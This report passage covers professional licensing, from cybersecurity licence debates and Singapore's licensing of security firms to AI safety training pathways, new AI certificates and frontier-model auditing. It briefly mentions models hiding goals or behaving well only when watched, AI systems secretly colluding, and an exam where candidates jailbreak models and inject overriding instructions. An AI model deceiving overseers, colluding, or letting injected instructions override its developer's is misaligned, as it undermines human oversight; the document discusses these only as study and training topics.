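The sponsors soon retreated. By August 2009, a draft would have made it illegal for uncertified people to call themselves cybersecurity professionals, according to a clause quoted in *Re: Ready to get your federal computer license?* (Kletnieks, 2009), a message to a network operators' mailing list. Like the CPA rule for accountants, this would have protected the title but not the work.

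The version that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in March 2010 did not require a licence. It told the president to commission a study of security training and certification from the National Academies, and then to set certification requirements for federal jobs. Owners of critical infrastructure would write requirements for their own staff and report the results of independent audits twice a year. A company that failed two audits in a row would have to agree a plan to fix the problems. The committee's report, *Cybersecurity Act of 2010* (2010), promised market-driven innovation instead of "a static checklist administered by a slow-moving bureaucracy". Even this milder version never passed the Senate (LegiScan, *US SB773*).

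### The committee that advised waiting

The Department of Homeland Security paid for a study of whether security was ready to become a profession, which jobs should come first, and whether the federal government should lead the effort alone. A department official described the plan at a 2012 conference on security education. Infosecurity Magazine's *Is it Time to License Cyber Security Professionals?* (2012) reports that the official cited medicine and aviation as evidence that people need a licence to be recognised as professionals.

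An eight-member National Research Council committee held three workshops and heard "almost every imaginable point of view". It reported in 2013 that the field was too diverse to treat as one occupation and was changing too fast for the rigid rules that usually come with professional status. Many people who do security work also have another job, such as running a company's computers, and some of them may never need professional status.

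The committee recommended professionalising a particular occupation only if it passed several tests, which the National Research Council's *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity* sets out. The occupation should be well defined, with:

- a common body of knowledge that is stable, though it may still grow
- stable duties and clear boundaries with other occupations
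- a career ladder tied to the credentials
- agreed ethical standards

An occupation doesn't need all four, but it is more ready if it has more of them. There must also be credible evidence of a problem with the current workforce, such as poor skills or a lack of accountability, and a compelling argument that the proposed measure would fix it. The benefits must also outweigh the drawbacks.

The most useful point in *Would Cybersecurity Professionalization Help Address the Cybersecurity Crisis?*, by the committee's leaders, is that the remedy must match the problem. Workers whose practical skills are out of date need continuing education and skill tests, while unethical conduct requires somebody with the power to enforce a code. The usual complaint, that the country has too few good security workers, is too vague to justify either remedy.

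The committee found a compelling and widely accepted case for only one occupation, digital forensics for use in court. Certification with regular retesting suits this work because law and procedure define it fairly narrowly and courts need to know whether to trust the examiner. Even so, one federal organisation told the committee that it wanted all its forensic experts certified so that courts would believe them, while another said it discouraged certification because a capable expert might fail an exam and a lawyer could use that to attack the expert's testimony.

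### What a barrier costs

The committee worried mainly that new requirements would reduce the number of people doing the work. Ronald Sanders, one of its members, said in Nextgov's *Cybersecurity Field Not Ready to Be Professionalized, Study Finds* (2013) that professionalising the whole field while demand exceeded supply "would likely be counterproductive".

Whether a licence improves security depends on how many workers leave rather than qualify, and on which ones leave. Suppose 100 workers each prevent ten break-ins a year, or 1,000 in total, and a new licence raises each licensed worker's figure to 11. If five people leave, the remaining 95 prevent 1,045 break-ins. If 15 leave, the remaining 85 prevent only 935. That loss would be smaller if the 15 were the weakest workers and larger if they were the best. The committee noted that some of the most effective people in security were self-taught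 hackers who might refuse to sit an exam.

Requiring credentials can shrink the workforce by keeping newcomers out or by driving out people already doing the work, such as a hospital employee who has taken on some security duties and must now meet two sets of rules. It can also attract people by making the occupation better known and its career path clearer. Because the drawbacks come sooner than the benefits, the committee suggested that governments and employers might encourage credentials at first without requiring them.

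The committee admitted that supply and demand in security were very hard to measure, and estimates of the worker shortage are still poor. If the shortage was smaller than it seemed, a barrier to entry would also have done less harm than it seemed. The committee's brief had also included ways of assessing how well people perform, but it left them out because nobody had discussed them at the workshops. It could therefore list ways a credential might affect quality, but could not estimate the size of the effect.

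### Bridges, software and bloodletting

The committee also thought it was probably too early to license security work, at least broadly, though licences might become useful as the science improved. A licensed civil engineer who approves a bridge design can say with some certainty that the bridge will stand under stated conditions. According to the National Research Council, nobody had equivalent knowledge about software or security. Security also has to withstand people who deliberately look for a way around it.

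CERIAS (2013) argued that much of what security workers knew was rules of thumb with little basis in science, and compared calling them professionals to giving that title to a man in the 1600s who knew how to let blood and apply leeches. A licence at that time would have shown that he followed the approved method of bloodletting, whether or not it helped patients.

Software engineers had already argued about licences for decades. The Association for Computing Machinery opposed them, while the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was more receptive. By 2013, according to the National Research Council, only Texas recognised professional software engineers, and the field was regulated mainly by customers' choices. Even in the older branches of engineering, only a small fraction of graduates hold a licence.

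Some people still wanted licences for security. In *A Model for Licensing IT Security*, Pokladnik (2013) compared the field with medicine, civil engineering, accountancy and electrical work, and argued that most of the difficulties could be solved if licences covered only areas such as critical infrastructure. A narrow scope reduces the burden on newcomers, who can learn in unlicensed areas, but the science is still missing. The next year Sean Kern, a professor at the National Defense University, proposed a national body like the American Medical Association that could grant and revoke licences. In *Should You Need a License to Practice Cybersecurity?*, Sternstein (2014) reports that Kern wanted the government to sponsor the body and then make it independent. The medical association is a mixed precedent, given Friedman's complaint that it restricted the supply of doctors.

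### Licensing firms in Singapore

Since April 2022, Singapore has licensed two kinds of security business, those that sell penetration testing and those that monitor clients' systems for signs of attack. Both services give outsiders deep access to a client's computers. Computer Weekly's *Singapore to start licensing cyber security service providers* reports that the government wanted to address the "information asymmetry" between these businesses and their customers, which is the problem in Akerlof's market. Anyone who sells these services without a licence risks a fine of up to S$50,000 and two years in prison.

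In Singapore, companies that sell penetration testing need a licence, but the testers on their payroll do not. Freelancers who deal directly with clients, firms that work for other security firms, and resellers also need one, according to the Cybersecurity Services Regulation Office's *Penetration Testing Service Licence*. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022) announced launch fees of S$500 for an individual and S$1,000 for a business.

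The licensing conditions mostly concern conduct. A licensee must not make false claims in its advertising, must avoid conflicts of interest, and may use what it learns about a client only to serve that client. It must tell the regulator within 30 days if one of its directors is convicted of fraud. It must also use "due care and skill", but the conditions do not require its testers to pass an exam. Such conditions can remove a dishonest firm from the market, but a client who wants a skilled tester still has to look for other evidence.

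The government has since added a requirement for the firm's own defences. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) gives licensees until December 31, 2026 to earn either the third tier of the Cyber Trust mark or the international ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Small firms and freelancers complained about the paperwork and asked for an easier route. The agency agreed to study one but kept the deadline. It dropped the requirement for a second certificate, in data protection, after penetration testers said they handled little personal data. It also extended the licence to five years.

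So the requirements grew stricter within four years, as critics of licensing would expect, though the agency also made some concessions. The regulator's *List of licensed business entities* (2026) ran to 42 pages in August, but its length is a poor measure of competition because at least seven of the entries were companies in the Accenture group. The agency's note on the changes gives no evidence about whether clients have received better tests since 2022. The agency could find out by having experts compare a sample of reports from before and after that date, without telling them which were which.

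Britain's CHECK scheme works like a licence for both firms and people, but only for the tests where a mistake could do the most damage. A tester without the UK Cyber Security Council's title can still work for private clients, so the rest of the market stays open to newcomers.

### The case for licensing AI engineers

In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposed that American law should require a licence to build AI. She wrote shortly after a boardroom crisis at OpenAI, which she took as evidence that companies would not govern themselves when safety meant giving up a competitive advantage. Under her proposal, a body of AI engineers would decide which degrees, exams and experience a licence required, and would write binding rules of practice. Boards could fine engineers or revoke their licences, and people harmed by an engineer's carelessness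 could sue for malpractice.

She described this as a familiar system, used in medicine, law, accounting and "every other form of engineering". The last comparison is overstated, because few engineers hold a licence. Her argument rests on several premises, and the history of security and software provides some evidence for or against each.

The first argument is that expertise is scarce and that officials, judges and the public cannot tell good AI engineering from bad, so the law should let engineers set the standard, as it lets cardiologists decide when to use a stent. The history of security supports the idea that practitioners can write a standard others will use, since volunteers wrote the first exam for the CISSP, which became the best-known certificate in the field. But outsiders then had little way to check whether the standard was good, and nobody has published an independent test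 of whether the exam predicts performance. Governments can also hire their own experts, as Britain did for CHECK and the United States did for the Orange Book.

Sharma's second premise is that people outside the contract suffer the harm. If a city commissions a bridge and it collapses, the citizens crossing it are hurt. Suppose an extra safety test costs an AI company $1 million and is expected to save the company $400,000 and everyone else $3 million. The company gains $600,000 by skipping the test, while the public loses $3 million. Someone must have a duty to protect outsiders, because testing engineers' knowledge would not change the company's incentive. A more skilled engineer would only calculate the same costs and savings more accurately.

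This is a better argument for regulation than Akerlof's because it applies even when the customer is an expert. It does not settle who should bear the duty. Sharma prefers engineers because they are involved from the start, while lawsuits against companies come after the damage and victims struggle to prove what went wrong. She also expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, so that victims can collect compensation. The European Union already gets part of this benefit without licensing individuals, by requiring those who test its banks' security to carry insurance.

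She mentions Enron, the energy company whose accounts misled the public, as a case where a professional's mistakes harmed outsiders. The example counts against her because accountants were already licensed, and licensing did not prevent the harm.

Her third premise is that experts can keep standards up to date better than legislators can. A law can require companies to red-team their models, but it cannot define good red-teaming for long, because what counts as good will change. Liutikas made much the same case against a government licence in 2009. Professional bodies have a worse record at this than either of them suggests. The US Defense Department can revise its job roles more often than ISC2 updates its programmes, though the NSA also relied on an outdated training standard for years. How often standards are revised seems to depend more on whether an organisation has the staff and the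 duty to revise them than on whether it is part of the state.

### Can a licence help an engineer say no?

Sharma also argues that a licence would help engineers resist pressure from their employers. Companies reward engineers for building quickly, and safety work causes delay. If the profession's rules required a safety check, an engineer could refuse to skip it, and a company that overruled the engineer would risk lawsuits. She compares this to a hospital that wants to cut its budget but cannot make its doctors commit malpractice.

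A voluntary certificate cannot do this. ISC2 can expel a member who breaks its code, but an employer can replace a member who refuses an order with somebody who never signed the code. A licence binds the replacement too, so this premise is the clearest reason to require a licence and not just a better exam.

Security workers have reason to doubt that a licence alone would give them enough authority. An article against licensing in Infosecurity Magazine argued that doctors and nurses control their decisions and the outcomes, whereas security staff seldom control either. Managers decide how much to spend and when to launch a product. Sharma replies that managers lack the technical knowledge to decide what is feasible or wise. That is true, but they can still overrule advice they do not understand. A law requiring a licensed engineer's signature before a launch would give the engineer a veto.

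The veto would also have to hold when a company seeks a second opinion. If the rule says only that testing must be "adequate", a company whose engineer refuses to sign can find another who honestly thinks the tests were good enough. Manufacturers shopped for lenient laboratories in much the same way. If the rule names the tests and the results a system must achieve, both engineers have to refuse a system that falls short. CHECK's rule that firms must record their objections to a worthless test protects less, but it stops the client from claiming ignorance later.

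### Licences before standards

A shield therefore depends on clear standards, and the obvious objection to Sharma is that AI lacks them. She answers that medicine and law are also partly arts, and that no rule book covers every surprise in an operation. Their standards began as crude bans on the worst practices and grew more detailed over time. She adds that AI already has some standards. People were building models without knowing enough basic statistics to judge whether a design suited its purpose, and a rule could forbid that. Researchers had ways to look for bias in data, and a 2023 White House order had endorsed red-teaming.

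This is a good reply to the comparison with bridges. Doctors do not guarantee that a patient will recover, and the law judges them by whether they followed accepted practice. It could judge AI engineers the same way. The 2013 committee would have partly agreed, since it asked for a stable core of knowledge and accepted that the rest would change.

This argument answers the comparison with bloodletting less well. Following accepted practice protects patients only if the practice works, and red-teaming is an activity that people can do well or badly. A licensing board that wrote detailed rules too soon could repeat the mistake of the Orange Book.

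The board could start with a short list of reckless practices and add to it as evidence arrived. That would limit the damage from a mistaken rule and would probably stop some careless firms from releasing badly designed products. It would help less with the most advanced systems, because their builders usually understand statistics. Sharma would also let the board decide who counts as an AI engineer, and suggests that it could later open some work to unlicensed developers, much as nurse practitioners took over some work from doctors. She concedes that the process would take years, and that licences could keep capable people out and make insurance ruinously expensive.

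Singapore's experience gives some support to her preference for licensing people over companies. She warns that company licences would strengthen the largest firms, and in Singapore the small firms were the ones that struggled with the new certificate. Engineers with their own licences could leave a large laboratory and prove their competence to investors. But a licence that required an accredited degree and years of experience would be a much higher barrier for a self-taught engineer than paying S$500 and obtaining a certificate for basic defences.

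## How do people qualify for AI safety work today?

Nobody needs a licence or a certificate to work on AI safety. Newcomers typically take a short course and then compete for a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises their work for a few months. Employers judge them largely by that work and by its reputation among people the employers trust. The organisations that certify security staff have started to sell AI certificates, mainly to people who already work in security, auditing or compliance.

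### Courses and bootcamps

Many people start with an online course from BlueDot Impact, a charitably funded training organisation. Its courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time. Most students begin with a general course on where AI is heading, then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people should prepare, and BlueDot's courses topped the list (*Survey results*, 2025). Several leaders thought someone with one to three years of relevant experience might need no other preparation to get hired, except in technical research.

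BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni and advertises that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. This can hardly mean that a quarter of all alumni now work on AI safety. That would be at least 2,500 people, nearly the whole field, since Dewi Erwan of BlueDot estimated in October 2026 that two to three thousand people in the world worked full time on making AI go well. The 25% might cover only recent graduates, or include jobs in biosecurity and government.

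ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London, teaches technical skills. Participants build small language models and study what happens inside them, train systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, and design tests of what a model can do. They finish with a project of their own. For the course that began in May 2026, ARENA received 571 applications and selected participants using a coding test and interviews. It looked for people who were skilled at programming in Python and likely to work on safety rather than on AI in general. Of the applicants, 27 started the course, or about one in twenty, and 26 finished. Twelve of those who finished had a doctorate or were working towards one.

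ARENA asked participants to rate themselves out of 10 before and after the course. Their average rating for testing language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3, and for reinforcement learning, the training method based on rewards, from 3.0 to 6.0. These are opinions, like those ISC2 collected from certificate holders, though ARENA asked people twice. Participants thought it would have taken them about ten weeks to learn the same material alone. Six had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the course ended, all secured before it began.

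### A few months with a mentor

Fellowships give newcomers a research project and a supervisor. MATS, one of the best known, runs for about three months and matches fellows with mentors from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and from independent research groups. It provides a stipend of $19,200, free housing and meals, and $24,000 worth of computing. Pivotal runs a nine-week programme in London for about 25 fellows at a time. At LASR Labs, also in London, teams of three or four spend 13 weeks writing a paper.

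Universities offer a slower route. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduces 14 doctoral students who will receive funding to study how AI systems interact, including how they might secretly collude.

| Programme | Length | Applications | Places | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, May 2026 | 5 weeks | 571 | 27 started | 5% |
| MATS (2026), summer | About 3 months | About 2,200 | About 120 offers | 5% |
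| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Not published | About 25 | Typically 3% |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | During a doctorate | 240 | 14 | 6% |

AI companies also run fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month programme since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the programme, and over 35% of past fellows joined the company full time. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. The main technical requirement is strong Python skills, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). OpenAI (2026) started a pilot fellowship in September and likewise puts research ability ahead of "specific credentials". Its fellows don't get access to the company's internal systems.

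That restriction limits what outsiders can learn. A company that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests must also keep it good at coding and following instructions. Managers interviewed by MATS said nobody can study this kind of work outside the leading laboratories. The laboratories mostly fill such jobs with engineers they already employ.

MATS reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI safety. That is a good record, but MATS accepts about one applicant in twenty, and many of the people it accepts would probably have found such jobs anyway. MATS could measure what the fellowship adds by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

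There may soon be more fellows than jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the evidence on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year. If only half of them wanted a permanent job, a field of two to three thousand people would have to grow by at least a third to employ them. The projection counts some people more than once, because they complete several programmes. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants came from AI safety work or another fellowship.

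### Do the entry tests pick the right people?

No independent study shows whether the main security exams predict performance. MATS has at least compared its entry tests with the ratings mentors later gave fellows.

In the summer 2026 round of MATS, a language model screened the applications and scored those that remained. About 600 people reached the mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted. For applicants who planned to run experiments, research skill counted for 50% of the score, technical skill for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1 if the person's experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring field and 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

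The multiplier can matter more than the quality of the research. Suppose a physicist scores 9 out of 10 for research and 7 for everything else. The multiplier reduces the 9 to 5.4, so the total is 6.2. A recent graduate with some AI safety experience who scores 7 for research, 6 for technical skill and 7 for soft skills keeps the full research score and totals 6.65. MATS may be right to prefer the graduate for a three-month project, but a preference like this makes it harder for experienced people to change fields.

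Earlier rounds used a commercial coding test called CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined three of those rounds. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. But among those who became fellows, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

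This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because mentors rated only people who got in. If MATS admitted anyone whose coding and research marks totalled at least 12 out of 20, an applicant with 4 for coding would need 8 for research, while one with 9 for coding would need only 3. The weak coders who got in would tend to be stronger researchers, so coding skill could look useless among fellows even if it helped. MATS could test whether it helps by admitting a few low scorers at random. Applicants for experimental work in autumn 2026 could still face a coding assessment of three to five hours.

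References from AI safety organisations also helped applicants get in. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that mentors rated fellows with such a reference 7.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores, having such a reference did not help predict mentors' ratings. The first comparison covered only 86 fellows, and the second only 59.

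The whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors rated several qualities separately, but fellows who did well on one tended to do well on all, which suggests that mentors were mostly recording a general impression. An employer would learn more from a fellow's research than from the ratings.

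AI has complicated these tests as well. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which applicants judge a proposed line of research. One possible result is "Cheated", for applicants who misused AI tools.

### Who gets hired

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. To judge candidates, they relied most on having worked with them, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they trusted. They relied less on credentials, interviews and even published papers. Ordinary academic references were little use because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

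In AI safety, a recommendation often counts for more than any test because senior researchers are scarce. Each can supervise only a few juniors properly, so organisations look for people who need little supervision and feel they cannot risk a bad hire. The CISSP, an information security certification, also requires an existing holder to vouch for each candidate, but only after the candidate has passed an exam.

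Recommendations favour people who already have connections. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant. This may bring in people who would not otherwise have applied, but mostly friends of people who have heard of Pivotal. The problem is worse for managers and operations staff. Because fellowships mainly select for research skill, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that personal connections are probably the best way for managers and operations staff to enter the field.

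People with no contacts in the field can show their skill by publishing work, as hackers did on Bugtraq. The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours strongly recommended sharing projects and writing in public. This suits people who have free time and are allowed to discuss their work. A security engineer at a bank, for example, may have done excellent work that nobody outside the bank can see.

Work tests let an unknown applicant show what they can do in a few hours, though somebody who applies to ten programmes may spend weeks on them. Employers learn more from trial projects, but these suit people who can leave a job and move to another city. Nationality also matters, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, who must already have permission to work in Britain, the United States or Canada. MATS, however, covers the cost of an American exchange visa. Some employers told Teichman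 that even three months was too short to tell independent researchers from people who worked well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people.

Gender bias is one possible source of unfairness in selection. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that among summer 2026 applicants who gave their gender, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women passed, a difference small enough to be chance. Women made up 31% of these applicants, so most of the gender imbalance arose before anyone reviewed an application.

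Beginners may find it harder to get a job in AI safety than they would expect from the number of courses. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) examined 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on June 17. About four (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. Most of the rest did not indicate seniority, so some may also have been open to beginners. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that managers wanted people who could lead work independently, although a few impressive projects could substitute for years of experience.

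AI may make this even harder. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Meanwhile, Anthropic has opened a residency for professors, company founders and senior engineers from other fields that pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

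### The new certificates

Most of the new AI certificates come from organisations that already sell other certificates. ISACA, which certifies auditors and security managers, has introduced the Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) credential. CompTIA has a certificate in AI security called SecAI+, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has one in AI governance. In *Be the First to Explore CSA's AI Safety Certification*, the Cloud Security Alliance announced the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE), which it developed with Northeastern University and planned to release in late 2025. Candidates complete online training and then take an exam.

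Learn Prompting, a smaller company, sells a practical exam. Its *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)* describes a test in which candidates have 24 hours to answer questions and attack language models. They try to get past a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) and to insert instructions that override its developer's (prompt injection). The exam costs $299, or $1,199 with a recorded course and a second attempt. Like ISC2, Learn Prompting sells lessons for its own exam, though the course is optional. It suggests that candidates have familiarity with language models rather than any earlier qualification.

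ISC2 is also working on a certificate in AI security. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* reports that ISC2 had already added questions about AI to all nine of its exams, but members and employers kept asking for a separate certificate. Volunteers will help define the subject and write the questions, and ISC2 hopes to begin beta testing in early 2027.

| Credential | Intended for | Main content |
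|---|---|---|
| AAISM (ISACA) | Experienced security professionals | Managing AI security, including governance, ethics, transparency and privacy |
| TAISE (Cloud Security Alliance) | Developers, auditors and governance staff | Governance, security, compliance and risks over a system's life |
| AIRTP+ (Learn Prompting) | Security professionals and AI practitioners | Prompt injection, jailbreaking and defences |
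| Planned certificate (ISC2, according to Axios) | People with some security experience; possibly AI specialists | Securing AI systems and managing threats and risks from AI |

ISACA argues that people cannot learn enough on the job. Someone at a bank might become expert at protecting a fraud-detection model but learn little about chatbots or medical systems, and might know how to stop a prompt injection without understanding bias or privacy law. This is a fair argument for broad training. ISACA supports it with figures on how many organisations have had AI security incidents and how few think they handle ethical concerns adequately. Those figures suggest a problem, but not that people who pass ISACA's exam are better at solving it.

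### Two meanings of AI security

People who have worked in both fields complain that security professionals and AI safety researchers use the phrase "AI security" differently. To a company's security team, it usually means protecting the AI tools the company uses, using AI to catch intruders, or avoiding trouble over privacy and compliance. Safety researchers also worry about attackers, especially those who might steal a powerful model, but they use the phrase to include keeping the model itself under human control. Security staff may also worry about losing control of a model, but their employers pay them to prevent incidents that would hurt the company this year.

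The certificates mostly use the security team's meaning, including the one with "safety" in its name. The Cloud Security Alliance promises to teach people to build systems "aligned with current regulations". An alignment researcher would call a system "aligned" if it pursues the aims its developers intended, and a system could comply with every regulation without doing that.

Three parts of AI safety work get little attention in the published outlines. The first is finding out whether a model has learned goals its developers did not intend, and whether it behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched. The second is testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A tester may need to jailbreak the model to get past its safeguards, and must then know enough biology to judge whether its answer would work. The third is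 overseeing AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, when a person cannot check every step.

ARENA covers some of this material. Its participants learn to plan and build tests of language models and agents, and the 2026 course added lessons on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users. So the people who study these subjects most closely often have no certificate, and an employer could hire a certified "AI safety expert" who has barely studied them.

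Examiners would have trouble catching up quickly. They can grade a prompt injection by whether it worked, much as the OSCP awards points for breaking into a computer, but they can't grade a candidate's judgment that a model has no hidden goals the same way, because researchers often can't tell whether a model has them.

### What the adverts ask for

In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Weronika Zurek analysed three years of AI safety and security adverts from the 80,000 Hours job board. Of 645 adverts from AI laboratories, 49% called for information security skills, 39% for software engineering and 37% for research. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, 54% of 215 adverts called for research skills, 39% for policy and 33% for software engineering. Many jobs needed more than one of these skills.

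The figures depend on which jobs 80,000 Hours chose to list and how it labelled them, but almost half is still a large share, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for AI security. Certificates might fill that gap. A security engineer who protects a laboratory's models from theft does much the same work as one at a bank, so existing security certificates may be of some use at the laboratory too.

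Zurek counted skills, not credentials, and there is no good count yet of how often employers ask for the new AI certificates. Older evidence suggests that employers will not automatically start asking for them. Gehlhaus and Pancorbo (2021), in *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications*, examined 56 million American adverts from 2010 to 2020 for jobs in or related to AI. Only 2.5% asked for an AI-related certificate, even under a broad definition that included engineering licences and general Microsoft certificates. Large technology companies mostly did not ask for such certificates, although several sold AI certificates themselves.

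Those adverts predate today's language models and every job in Zurek's sample. Demand could grow if governments or large customers began to require a certificate, as the US Defense Department did in security. ISC2 reports constant requests from members and employers, but this is weaker evidence because ISC2 has a product to sell, and people who ask for a certificate may not insist on it when they hire.

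### The case for starting early

The IAPP argues that AI governance should become a profession before the law requires it. Governance staff turn laws and company policies into daily practice, for example by deciding who must approve a new AI system and what records to keep. When the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, the IAPP predicted that organisations would soon need hundreds of thousands of governance staff. It warned that if nobody trained them until the rules took effect, the public would wait longer for the protection the rules were meant to provide.

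The IAPP's main evidence is the history of its own field, privacy. The profession was already growing when laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began requiring organisations to make a qualified person responsible for compliance. Demand then grew far faster than the supply of trained people, and many organisations were still catching up long after the law took effect. The IAPP thinks that earlier training, certification and a shared vocabulary would have reduced the shortage. It suggests retraining people from privacy, security and risk management to fill the gap in AI governance.

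The IAPP sells training and certificates, so it would gain from this, but the argument about timing is reasonable because a company cannot train a competent compliance officer in the week a law takes effect. The comparison with privacy is less helpful for deciding what to teach, because by the IAPP's account, privacy had decades of agreement on common principles before demand rose sharply. People who trained in AI governance from an early draft of the AI Act would have had to relearn whatever legislators changed, and an exam written that early might have kept testing the old version.

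The argument for an exam is strongest for jobs defined by law, where an exam can at least test whether someone knows the current rules. It is weaker for the researchers and engineers who test models for hidden goals or dangerous abilities. That field is short of senior people who can judge new work and supervise others, and an earlier exam would not have produced more of them.

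## Who counts as qualified to audit or red-team a frontier AI system?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, but nobody has settled what those auditors need to know. The agreement is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six companies signed with President Trump on September 29. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

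*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord with four layers. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent "external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

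The companies set dates at a meeting with officials in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

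The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work, and they will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could spend that month helping to write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

The auditor's job is also unclear. The accord calls for someone to assess whether the controls work. According to the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the team and the auditor are there "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model requires understanding how it behaves, but assessing controls may mostly involve reading records and interviewing staff.

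### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes that person independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Customers might still take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

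In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules. He argues that a credible market protects the public and also keeps careful auditors from being undercut by competitors, which is how Akerlof's problem affects sellers.

Both writers work for firms that sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, which offers the kind of accredited AI assessment the article recommends. But their main complaint is correct, and it is easy to check because the accord is so short.

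Their interest matters more in deciding what the rules should be. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and are attacked, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. She thinks an audit needs both, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. That seems right, but the two groups are competing for the same work, as Abbott's theory would predict. A rule that stressed formal independence and quality reviews would probably suit established audit firms, which already have them. One that required experience of testing frontier models would suit specialists such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

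### The Illinois rule

Illinois has gone further than the White House by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It became the first American state to do so on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

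An Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence" to do the work. The developer chooses the auditor, so it will usually be the first to judge whether a candidate is competent. Developers also had some influence on the rule. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications after concerns from Anthropic, among others. A company has good reasons to want a competent auditor, who will need to see its secrets, but it also has less legitimate reasons to want a lenient one.

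The law is more specific about independence and access. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the report within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must get unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, though the developer may impose security and confidentiality procedures. The ban on financial interests rules out an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but presumably not one who hopes to be hired again next year.

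Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Illinois has in effect left somebody else to write them before 2028. Whoever publishes the first widely used standard could gain legal influence without being named in the law, much as the American Medical Association did with its list of medical schools.

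Under this law, the audit tests whether a company followed its own published safety framework, which limits the faults that even a well-qualified auditor can find. If the company promised to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can check whether it did. A company that promised only a vague review can comply by doing one. The auditor's report must also contain recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026), so the auditor can at least point out that a promise is weak.

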